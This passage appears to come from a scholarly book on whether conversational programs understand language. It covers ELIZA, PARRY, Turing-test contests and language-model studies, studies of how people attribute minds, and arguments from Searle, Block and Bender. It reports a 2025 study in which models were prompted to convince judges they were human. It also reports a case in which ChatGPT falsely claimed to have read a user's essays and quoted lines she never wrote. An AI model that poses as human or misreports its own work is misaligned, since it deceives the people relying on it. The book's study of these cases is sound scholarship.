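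Garfinkel tried to make this work fail in order to expose it. He and a student, William Korn, tested LYRIC, a teaching program similar to ELIZA, at the University of California in 1969. Garfinkel typed hesitations such as "Uh" and "Well", and the session ended with the message "MACHINE DOWN". In another session, Korn answered the program's questions with the words of a Beatles song until it printed an apology and a message that it had to return control to its supervisor. Korn also wrote a script that printed "Your what?" whenever a user typed "my". Fifteen of these runs survive. In the best-documented ones, the experimenters did the typing, so those runs provide little evidence of how an unsuspecting user would have behaved.

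Weizenbaum and Garfinkel were partly describing different things, since Weizenbaum's word "delusional" refers to what users believed and Garfinkel described what they did. A person can treat a program as a conversation partner without believing anything false about it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew she was typing to a machine, may have done this.

In *The Second Self* (1984), Sherry Turkle describes ELIZA users who deliberately avoided questions they knew would confuse the program and phrased their remarks to get lifelike replies. Some felt let down once they had worked out its tricks. Users who can avoid a program's weaknesses know a good deal about them, so a long and intimate conversation with ELIZA is poor evidence that the user credited it with too much understanding. However, Turkle's evidence comes from observation and interviews, and does not show what share of users were knowingly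 maintaining the illusion and what share believed it.

### PARRY

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had wanted computers to treat patients, next built PARRY, a program that imitated a man with paranoia. He and his colleagues described it in 1971. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) repeats a remark by Güzeldere and Franchi that PARRY's strategy was "somewhat the reverse of ELIZA's". The therapist simulated by ELIZA had no personality and revealed nothing about itself, while PARRY's character brought up his anxieties unprompted.

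Colby and Hilf (1972) explain how PARRY worked in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...*. The program compared each sentence with patterns classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" raised a number labelled anger, and a threat of electric shock raised one labelled fear. A third number, mistrust, depended on those two. Benevolent and neutral remarks lowered all three. PARRY then selected a ready-made sentence to suit the topic and the current numbers. If it recognised nothing, it could ask what the interviewer meant, stay on the subject or bring up a new one.

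Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospitalised paranoid patient by teletype, half of them starting with the patient. They knew that a computer carried the messages, but not that one of the interviewees might be a program. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) describes conditions that favoured PARRY. Spelling mistakes disrupted the program, so a colleague, Sylvia Weber, corrected the psychiatrists' typing before it reached PARRY, but she did not edit PARRY's replies. Only three patients took part, one of them six times.

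The psychiatrists rated the paranoia in the replies from 0 to 9, and 33 others did so from the transcripts. In the 41 pairs of final ratings, the patient scored higher in 20, PARRY scored higher in 15, and 6 were ties. This was a fair test of whether PARRY produced recognisable signs of paranoia, because PARRY could have failed it. The 33 readers also received interviews with patients who were not paranoid, and nearly all their ratings for those were zero. A version of PARRY with stronger reactions and delusions about the Mafia scored above the patients, and a milder version scored below them.

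Colby and Hilf then asked judges to tell a person from a machine, as in the imitation game from Alan Turing's 1950 paper, where a judge exchanges typed messages with both. They mailed pairs of transcripts to psychiatrists and, in case psychiatrists knew too little about computers, to members of a computing society. They later repeated the test with a version of PARRY that printed its usual sentences in random order, whatever the interviewer had typed.

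| Judges | The patient's rival | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 41 of 100 | 21 (51%) |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 67 of 100 | 32 (48%) |
| Psychiatrists | PARRY answering at random | 69 of 200 | 34 (49%) |

Both groups did about as well with PARRY as they would have by tossing a coin. The samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the psychiatrists runs from 36% to 66.5%, so psychiatrists in general might have been able to pick out the patient nearly two times in three. The last row matters more than the sampling error, because the random version misled 51% of the judges and a perfect imitation of a patient would mislead half. In the formula for a passed test, *a* and *s* are therefore both about 0.5, so a wrong verdict leaves the probability that the program has the ability unchanged. Colby himself concluded that when a poor model passes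 a test, "it strongly suggests the test is weak".

The judges' recorded comments show why paranoia made the test so easy. When a psychiatrist asked "How do you mean?", PARRY printed "Shouldn't I be?", and the psychiatrist blamed his own question. When PARRY answered his next question with another question, he called this "evasiveness about my evasiveness" and characteristic of paranoia. He then asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY printed "No one has any power over gangsters". The psychiatrist recognised a non sequitur but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly, so he took a failure to understand the question as a possible symptom. This interpretation was reasonable, since one of the real patients ended an answer by saying that the "number one guy" always has four and five letters in his last name. A different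 psychiatrist thought this real patient seemed "somewhat like a put-on".

Weizenbaum mocked the method in a 1974 letter to a computing journal. He offered a model of infantile autism that ran on an electric typewriter and, he claimed, matched patients' behavior by not responding at all.

Colby and his colleagues learned more when they instead asked another 400 psychiatrists to rate the replies on twelve dimensions, with each group of judges rating four. PARRY scored higher than the patients on failure to comprehend language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness, while the patients scored higher on delusions. The random version scored even higher than PARRY on the first three. So psychiatrists could see that PARRY understood less than a patient did, and that the random version understood less than PARRY, even though they could not tell which transcript came from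 a machine. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *How to Use and How Not to Use Turing-Like Tests*, recommended ratings of this kind because they show a builder what to improve.

PARRY also benefited because the judges who had to identify the machine could only read the interviews, not follow up a suspicious answer. The interviewers could have followed up, but they had no reason to look for a program. Colby and Hilf conceded in 1972 that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing themselves.

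### Prizes for seeming human

In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner began sponsoring an annual contest that let judges ask their own questions. At the first one, in Boston, ten members of the public typed to programs and hidden people, and each conversation was limited to one topic. Joseph Weintraub's program won with the topic "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a person. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, a woman who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a machine, and one of them thought no human would know so much about the subject.

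The computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticised the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Turing's judge may ask about anything, and Shieber argued that most of the test's power comes from that freedom. The Loebner rules removed it by limiting the topics and telling judges not to use trickery. Choosing whimsy as a topic then excused irrelevant answers, as paranoia had for PARRY. Shieber wrote that people had known since ELIZA that "a test based on fooling people is confoundingly simple to pass". He also thought the prize was premature, and compared it to a prize for flying in Leonardo da Vinci's time, which would have gone to whoever attached the best springs to his feet and would have taught nobody anything about flight. The organisers later dropped the topic restriction, but entrants kept winning with scripted evasions and jokes. The contest last ran in 2019.

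A chatbot called Eugene Goostman received far more publicity in June 2014. It persuaded a third of 30 judges that it was human at an event that the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London, and the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a ready explanation for its poor English and its ignorance. The organisers took their 30% threshold from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Turing did not propose the figure as a pass mark.

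### Turing tests of language models

Language models were better than earlier programs at passing for human, but ELIZA remained surprisingly competitive. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran an online test in 2023 in which a judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was a person. Open Culture's *Before ChatGPT, There Was ELIZA* (2024) reports that judges recognised other humans only 63% of the time. In the first version of the study, judges took GPT-4 with the most successful instructions for a person in 41% of conversations, ELIZA in 27%, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, in only 14%.

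GPT-3.5 could write a coherent essay on most subjects and ELIZA could not, so ELIZA's higher ranking reflects the judges' assumptions. Jones and Bergen suggested that ELIZA's replies revealed little and lacked the helpful, wordy manner that people had learned to expect from AI. Some judges thought it was too bad to be a current model and must be an uncooperative person. By 2023, ELIZA benefited because people expected a machine to converse better, whereas in the 1960s it had benefited because people thought a machine could not converse at all.

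The 2025 study *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* came closer to Turing's design. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the human. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who played 1,023 games. They tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, with and without a persona. They instructed every model to convince the judge that it was human. The persona instructions also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona served as baselines.

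| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

ELIZA serves as a baseline here, as the random version did for PARRY, and this time the result is better for the test. Judges preferred the real person to ELIZA in 77% of games, so they were not simply guessing. Still, it is striking that they chose a program from the 1960s over a real person in nearly a quarter of games. ELIZA also represents only one kind of shortcut, so this baseline does not show how well a program would do if it had a good command of casual style and understood little else.

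If judges could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked the model as the human half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they were detecting a difference fairly reliably but misinterpreting it. They had an idea of how a human types, and the model in its persona fitted that idea better than the humans did.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the model, so the score cannot measure how much the model understands. The result was not necessarily just a trick, though. GPT-4.5 had to apply a general description of a character to questions that nobody had written down beforehand, and keep a consistent voice for five minutes. The same page of instructions would not have helped ELIZA, which cannot follow instructions. GPT-4.5's performance is some evidence of understanding under the working definition, which is using what a text says in new cases. It is evidence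 of only a modest ability, because the judges made small talk in most games. It would also be a mistake to infer a lack of understanding from GPT-4o's low score. A system could understand every word and still fail a Turing test because it was polite, so the fact that judges correctly identified GPT-4o as a machine about four times in five does not show whether it understood them.

Colby was also right to suspect that judges do worse when they can only read. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024), Rathi and colleagues gave new judges the transcripts of earlier games, which put them in the same position as readers of a published conversation. These judges were less accurate than the people who had asked the questions, and they judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the actual humans.

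Short games and casual players probably make the models look better than they would under determined questioning. *Human or Not?* (Jannai et al., 2023) describes a public game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a model. They were right 68% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when the partner was a model. Today's models are much more capable than those in any of these studies. But longer games with expert judges would still test how well a model imitates a person, and developers who want a useful assistant have little reason to train for that.

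### What changes people's verdicts

Other experiments study how people respond to a machine that they know is a machine. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to them without thinking. In their politeness experiment, a computer taught participants some facts, and they then rated its performance on the same computer, on a different one or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave kinder ratings, as people often do when a teacher asks how the lesson went, although participants denied that they would ever be polite to a machine.

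Nass and Moon explained the results as mindless habit in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000). This explanation supports Garfinkel more than Weizenbaum, because the behaviour did not depend on a false belief about the computer. But when Heyselaar repeated the experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), participants were no more polite to the computer that had taught them. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new to people. If so, some of the current reactions to language models will also fade, although desktop computers never conversed with people as language models do.

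Fluent language may be a stronger cue than any that Nass's computers gave. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) points out that for most of history only people could produce open-ended, meaningful language, so it made sense to assume a mind behind it. Capraro worries that people will also infer that humans think like language models because the models speak like humans, which could lead people to underrate human thought. No experiment has yet measured how common this belief is, and Capraro presents its consequences as hypotheses.

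In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 4,600 people to tell human-written personal profiles, such as those on dating sites, from machine-written ones. Accuracy was close to 50%. People wrongly took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author. When the researchers selected machine-written profiles for such features, people judged them to be human-written more often than the real ones.

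Readers can judge the same text differently depending on who they believe wrote it. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery compared poems by ten well-known English-language poets with imitations by GPT-3.5. Their 1,634 participants correctly guessed whether a human or a machine wrote a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, participants rated a poem lower if they had been told that a machine wrote it, whether or not that was true. Telling readers that a machine wrote a text may protect them against over-attribution, but here it also lowered their ratings of poems by famous poets.

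In some of these studies, researchers asked people directly whether AI has a mind. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, on a scale from 1 to 100. Two-thirds chose something above the lowest point. That group includes anyone who allowed even a slight possibility, which is not absurd, so the result does not show that "most people think ChatGPT is conscious", as reports sometimes claim. People who used ChatGPT more gave higher ratings. Using it may have persuaded them, or people inclined to see a mind in the program may enjoy using it more, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two explanations.

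In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto and colleagues had 410 people rate a model's mental capacities, then let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. People who rated the model as more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotions, took somewhat less. Whether or not Dawkins is right that Claude is conscious, such a belief may not be what leads people to rely on a wrong answer.

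The wording of the answer has a clearer effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to difficult questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. People overestimated how often the model was right, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less accurately than the internal confidence did.

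Steyvers and colleagues then changed only the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident in the answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. When the researchers chose the phrase to match the model's internal confidence, people made more accurate estimates and got better at picking out the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found a similar benefit in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some of the wrong answers.

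## Arguments about what output can prove

An experiment can measure how often judges take a program for a person. Whether they would be right to credit it with understanding depends partly on what understanding is, and philosophers and AI researchers were arguing about that before any program could hold a conversation. Some of their arguments would apply to any program, however well it performed, while others depend on how a particular program works or was trained and can stop applying when the technology changes.

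### Turing's oral examination

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the word "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he called absurd. In the game, typed conversation hides the machine's body and voice but lets the interrogator raise almost any subject. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two numbers and the solution to a chess problem.

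Turing meant success in the imitation game to count for more than failure. He conceded that a machine could lose even if it did something that deserved to be called thinking, because its thinking might be very different from a person's. He also expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that if we can only be sure a machine thinks by being that machine, we can only be sure another person thinks by being that person. In practice, he said, we adopt the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He then described an oral examination of the kind used to find out whether a student has learnt something "parrot fashion". The examiner asks a poet whether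 "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the poet says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the poet answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so someone who had only memorised a few remarks about the poem would soon be unable to answer.

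The oral examination is better evidence of understanding than the imitation game, because the examiner checks for understanding, while the interrogator only tries to identify the human. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows a related distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between "friendly conversation", in which an ordinary person takes the replies at face value, and "aggressive probing", in which an expert searches for what is missing. Rapaport reads Turing as describing how people come to judge something intelligent, not as proposing a formal test. Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who thought Turing intended the paper more as "propaganda" than as a contribution to philosophy.

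We credit other people with understanding partly because of what they say, and partly because they have brains like ours and learned language much as we did. A machine that gives the same answers lacks that second kind of evidence, so we should treat its answers as weaker evidence of understanding, though still as some evidence.

### SAM and the lobster

In the mid-1970s a group at Yale led by the AI researcher Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson claimed that a program could understand stories. They started from the fact that stories leave most things out. If John orders lobster in a restaurant and leaves a large tip, readers assume that he ate the lobster. Schank and Abelson explained such inferences with scripts, which are stored descriptions of routine situations. According to Bower and colleagues (1979), the theory holds that people learn hundreds of scripts through experience,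 each with standard roles, objects and actions.

The program was called SAM, for Script Applier Mechanism. An early version had scripts for riding a bus, riding the subway and eating in a restaurant. The restaurant script took up about 64,000 characters and listed the events that could happen there, in order, with the causal links between them. SAM first turned each sentence of a story into a standard representation, so that "John walked into Leone's" and "John came into Leone's from the subway" matched the same event in the script. It then filled in the events the script placed between the ones mentioned. This produced a chain of causes and effects, which SAM used instead of the original sentences to answer questions.

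*What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert, 1975) gives the example of a story in which a hostess seats John and gives him a menu, and he orders lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story does not mention eating or paying. When asked what John ate, SAM printed "Lobster", and when asked who paid the bill, it printed "John". When asked whether he enjoyed the lobster, it printed "Probably".

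SAM used a ranked list of goals to answer questions about why something happened. Eating was the main goal, followed by getting to the restaurant, being seated, ordering, paying and leaving. Below those were smaller steps, such as getting a menu. SAM usually answered by naming a goal that the action led to. For example, the hostess gave John a menu so that he could order, and he paid so that he could leave. SAM also had a rule for deciding what a question was about. When someone asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, it printed "No, the hostess gave John a menu." Every customer gets a menu in the script, but different people may bring it, so the rule treated the question as being about who brought it.

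Schank and Abelson used the word "understand" for SAM without qualification. The abstract of their 1975 paper, *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, describes SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand". Two years later, in the *Plans* chapter of their book on scripts, they admitted that nobody could write a script for every possible story, and proposed more general knowledge about planning to cover the rest. Schank wrote in a 1978 paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, that SAM "understands stories about domains about which it has knowledge".

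The claim had more support than any similar claim about ELIZA would have had, because SAM drew correct conclusions that were not in the text. But nearly all of those conclusions had been stored in advance, and Lehnert openly acknowledged SAM's limits outside the script. In one of her stories, a waiter drops John's hamburger on the floor and John eats it anyway. A reader guesses that John didn't see it fall, but SAM could not infer this. It also could not tell that smoke coming from a wall matters to the story while smoke coming from a barbecue pit does not. SAM therefore failed part of the working definition of understanding, which includes noticing when something does not fit.

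### The Chinese room

A better program could overcome the dropped-hamburger objection to SAM, but not the objection raised by the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle used Schank's work as his example but said that the argument did not depend on its details and also applied to ELIZA and SHRDLU. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that its program explains how people understand. He did not object to using programs as tools for studying the mind.

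Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he passes out answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and as good as the ones he gives to questions about English stories. He understands the English stories but none of the Chinese, even though he has done everything with the Chinese that a computer following the same rules would do.

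The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The second step rests on a broader claim that rules about the shapes of symbols (syntax) can never supply what the symbols mean (semantics). Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does, and he allowed that people might build another. But he denied that running a program could be enough to make a machine think.

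The most common reply, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know that a certain symbol meant hamburger. He also thought the reply's defenders assumed what they had to prove. By the same reasoning, he argued, his stomach might count as understanding something, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

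John McCarthy thought Searle had drawn the wrong conclusion from the version in which the man memorises the rules. In McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the man is Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head is Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde understands no Chinese, but Jekyll might. The philosopher David Cole later supported this idea with an example. If somebody asked the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. His own beliefs and memories would play no part in producing them, so if anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle.

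McCarthy and Cole are right that Searle's argument has a gap. The thought experiment shows that Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but his argument also needs the claim that nothing else does. McCarthy and Cole haven't shown that the room contains a second mind, though, and good answers can't show it without assuming the point in dispute. Searle wanted the thought experiment to rule out understanding in the room, but it leaves the question open.

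Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but argue that it could if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. The camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, and he would send out others without knowing that they moved an arm. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this showed only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between a word and the world. Another link might be the right kind, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

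Supporters of the brain-simulator reply suggest a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the nerves with water pipes, had the man turn the valves, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the plumbing understood Chinese. He held that the simulation would copy the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument relies on a feeling that waterworks can't understand, whereas the original relied on what Searle would know from the inside. Someone who had never encountered a living brain might have the same feeling about brain tissue.

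Critics repeated Turing's point that we can judge whether other people understand only by their behaviour. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thought it had to be more than a program and its output.

This answer also limits how useful the argument is for judging real programs. Searle assumes that the room performs perfectly, so his argument gives no reason to expect a program to fail at anything, and no test result could count for or against it. The argument can't help a lawyer judge whether a program has understood a contract well enough to find the dangerous clause. The room understands Chinese by the working definition, which concerns what a system can do with a text. Searle would say that this definition leaves out the important part, which he tied to consciousness in later work.

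### Dennett and the thermostat

Searle ridiculed McCarthy for writing that even a thermostat can have beliefs. If "that hunk of metal on the wall" had beliefs, he wrote, minds would be everywhere and the science of mind would have nothing to explain. McCarthy answered that he attributed beliefs only where doing so was the best way to express what someone knew about a system. If someone tells a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child knows what the furnace will do without knowing how a thermostat works.

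Dennett turned this idea into a general theory of belief. People can predict a chess computer's moves by studying its circuits or its program, but both methods are too slow to use during a game. It is quicker to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and then work out which move would be sensible. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, he argued that if we can reliably predict a wide range of something's behaviour this way, it really has beliefs, and no further fact about its internal workings is needed.

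Searle thought Dennett's theory confuses having a belief with behaving as if one had it. Under the theory, though, an attribution of understanding has to predict behavior well, which rules out some programs that talk. A user who believes that ELIZA understands what a boyfriend is will expect it to object when told that a toaster made someone come to see it. ELIZA won't object, so Dennett has no reason to accept the attribution. With a language model, one would have to test whether a belief attributed on the strength of one answer also predicts what the model does when somebody rephrases the question, argues with it or gives it a task that depends on the belief. Such experiments can show whether the attribution predicts behavior, but not whether the model has the belief in Searle's sense. Dennett thought there was no such further question to answer.

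### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent. Block described a machine that would be a counterexample to any theory that judges intelligence by behaviour alone.

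The programmers of Block's machine list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for a conversation that starts with all three lines so far, and it continues like this until the hour is up. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it would do as well as a person in any Turing test of that length.

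Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn. After 30 turns, the machine's list must cover 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. This does not harm Block's logical point that if such a machine is even conceivable, intelligence and sensible behaviour are not the same thing. Some critics dispute the point itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, for example, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

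For real systems, the arithmetic supports Turing more than Block. A program that can talk for an hour about whatever a stranger brings up has no room to store every possible conversation, so it must work out at least some of its replies. Turing had something like this in mind when he said that a machine which kept up good answers in the sonnet examination would not be "an easy contrivance", such as a recording of somebody reading a poem. This argument does not show how the program works out its replies. A program could also have stored answers to common questions, so an examiner learns more from unusual ones.

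### The octopus on the cable

Block's and Searle's conclusions apply to every computer program, but other critics looked at how particular programs work. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the Chinese room understands nothing, but they blamed its method of matching symbols by rule and expected more from networks that work like the brain. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a network trained only on linguistic form, such as text, has "a priori no way to learn meaning". By form they meant the observable marks and sounds of a language. By meaning they meant the connection between that form and what a speaker intends to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute had started with a blog post and a long argument on Twitter in 2018.

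In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A reports building a coconut catapult, the octopus can send the kind of praise B used to send, and A will find a sensible meaning in it, much as ELIZA's users did. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't help because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

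One reply, made for language models by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill in 2022, is that much of meaning lies in the relations between words. Knowing what "postpone" means is largely knowing how it relates to "meeting", "later" and "cancel", and text is full of evidence about that. The reply is more convincing for "postpone" than for "red". Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) offer a different defence, which concerns what words refer to. Someone who knows only the name "Peano", from hearing it in conversation, can still use it to refer to the mathematician, because other people's use of the name leads back to him. Models learn from text written by people whose words already referred to things, so the models' words may refer to those things too. But a person who knows only Peano's name understands very little about Peano, and the same could be true of a model.

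Another reply is that the argument no longer applies to the leading models. Developers now train them on images as well as text, let them run code and search the web, and reward them for correct answers. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only on form and allowed that other kinds of data might supply some meaning, so these changes reduce the number of systems the claim covers but don't refute it. They don't affect Searle's argument, because he would treat an image as more symbols.

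The octopus story also suggested limits on what text-trained systems could do, and later models have exceeded some of them. Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got useless replies, whereas later models give sensible advice. A defender can correctly point out that the octopus had overheard only two people chatting, while the models have read a great deal about bears. But a defender who says this concedes that a system can learn from text how to cope with such an emergency. Anyone who still holds that the system has not learned the meaning of "bear" is making a claim closer to Searle's, which no performance could disprove.

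Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that passing the Turing test requires only the ability to simulate conversation, and that ELIZA had made this apparent by 1966. She suggests that when researchers report that a language model can reason, what they take it to be doing may not match what it does, which is to repeatedly produce likely next words. Such a mismatch could explain why readers find sense in vague or mistaken answers. It does less to explain answers that prove correct when checked, because the description "producing likely words" does not specify what a system has to work out for the correct words to be the likely ones.

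### Meaningful sentences, and understanding by degrees

Recent work separates the question of whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything from whether the chatbot understands them. If Claude prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", most users would call the sentence true. Many philosophers of language doubt that it means anything, because an influential theory holds that a speaker must intend to communicate something for their words to have meaning, and chatbots may have no intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, among others, want to revise the theory to accommodate chatbots. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think the revision is unnecessary. They call meaning "a low bar" and argue that social conventions and the mechanical side of producing language are enough to give a sentence its ordinary meaning, whether or not a mind is behind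 it.

Stone and Stojnić's main example is a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose among her essays and sent it links to them. ChatGPT praised each one and said it was reading "every word", but it had not retrieved the essays, and it quoted lines she had never written. They point out that we can call these statements false only if they mean something. So on their account, accepting that a chatbot's sentences are meaningful, or even true, does not commit us to saying that it understands anything. Deciding whether its words refer to the world does not settle whether it can use them to draw the right conclusions.

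Other researchers do not treat understanding as a yes-or-no question. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether they agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems. A language model draws on statistical patterns in more text than anyone could read, while people rely on compact ideas about causes that they can form from a few examples.

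Searle had already heard the objection that understanding comes in degrees, and he agreed that it does. He understood English well, French less well, German still less and Chinese not at all. But he said that a computer, like his car and his adding machine, understood nothing. Anyone who answers him with a graded view has to specify what a system with a little understanding can do that a system with none cannot.

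Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) propose three levels of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. At the first, a system connects different appearances of the same thing, such as a name and a description that refer to the same bridge. At the second, it keeps track of facts and how they change. At the third, it has found a general principle that makes a collection of memorised facts unnecessary. They look for these abilities inside the network, but one can apply the same levels to SAM by reading its script. SAM recognised several descriptions of entering a restaurant as the same event, and it kept track of who had the menu and who had paid. It had no general principle about why people refuse food that has been on the floor.

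## Expert systems compared with specialists

Doctors can judge a program's advice without agreeing on what understanding is. The Stanford team that built MYCIN had the program and several specialists prescribe for the same meningitis patients, then asked other specialists to rate the prescriptions without knowing who wrote which. The judges rated the program's prescriptions at least as highly as the specialists'. The significance of this result depends on how the program chose its drugs and which kinds of patients the trial left out.

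### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

A severe infection can kill before the laboratory identifies the organism, so the doctor has to choose antibiotics on incomplete evidence. MYCIN advised on that choice using about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints one of the rules in both LISP, the program's language, and English. The rule uses the Gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two classes. If an organism is Gram-negative and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes one cause of meningitis.

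MYCIN used its rules in reverse, a method called backward chaining. It started with a goal, such as the identity of an organism, found every rule whose conclusion concerned that goal, and checked each rule's conditions against the facts it had. If it could not check a condition, that condition became a new goal. When no rule could supply the answer, the program asked the doctor. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the program needed an organism's category to identify it. One rule could determine the category from the Gram stain, the shape, the organism's use of oxygen and whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The program already had the first three facts, so it asked about the hospital.

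Doctors answered in single words or stock phrases. The builders interpreted these answers with roughly the same keyword methods as ELIZA and PARRY, as they acknowledged in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their 1984 book on the project. The methods worked well here because each question allowed only a few sensible answers.

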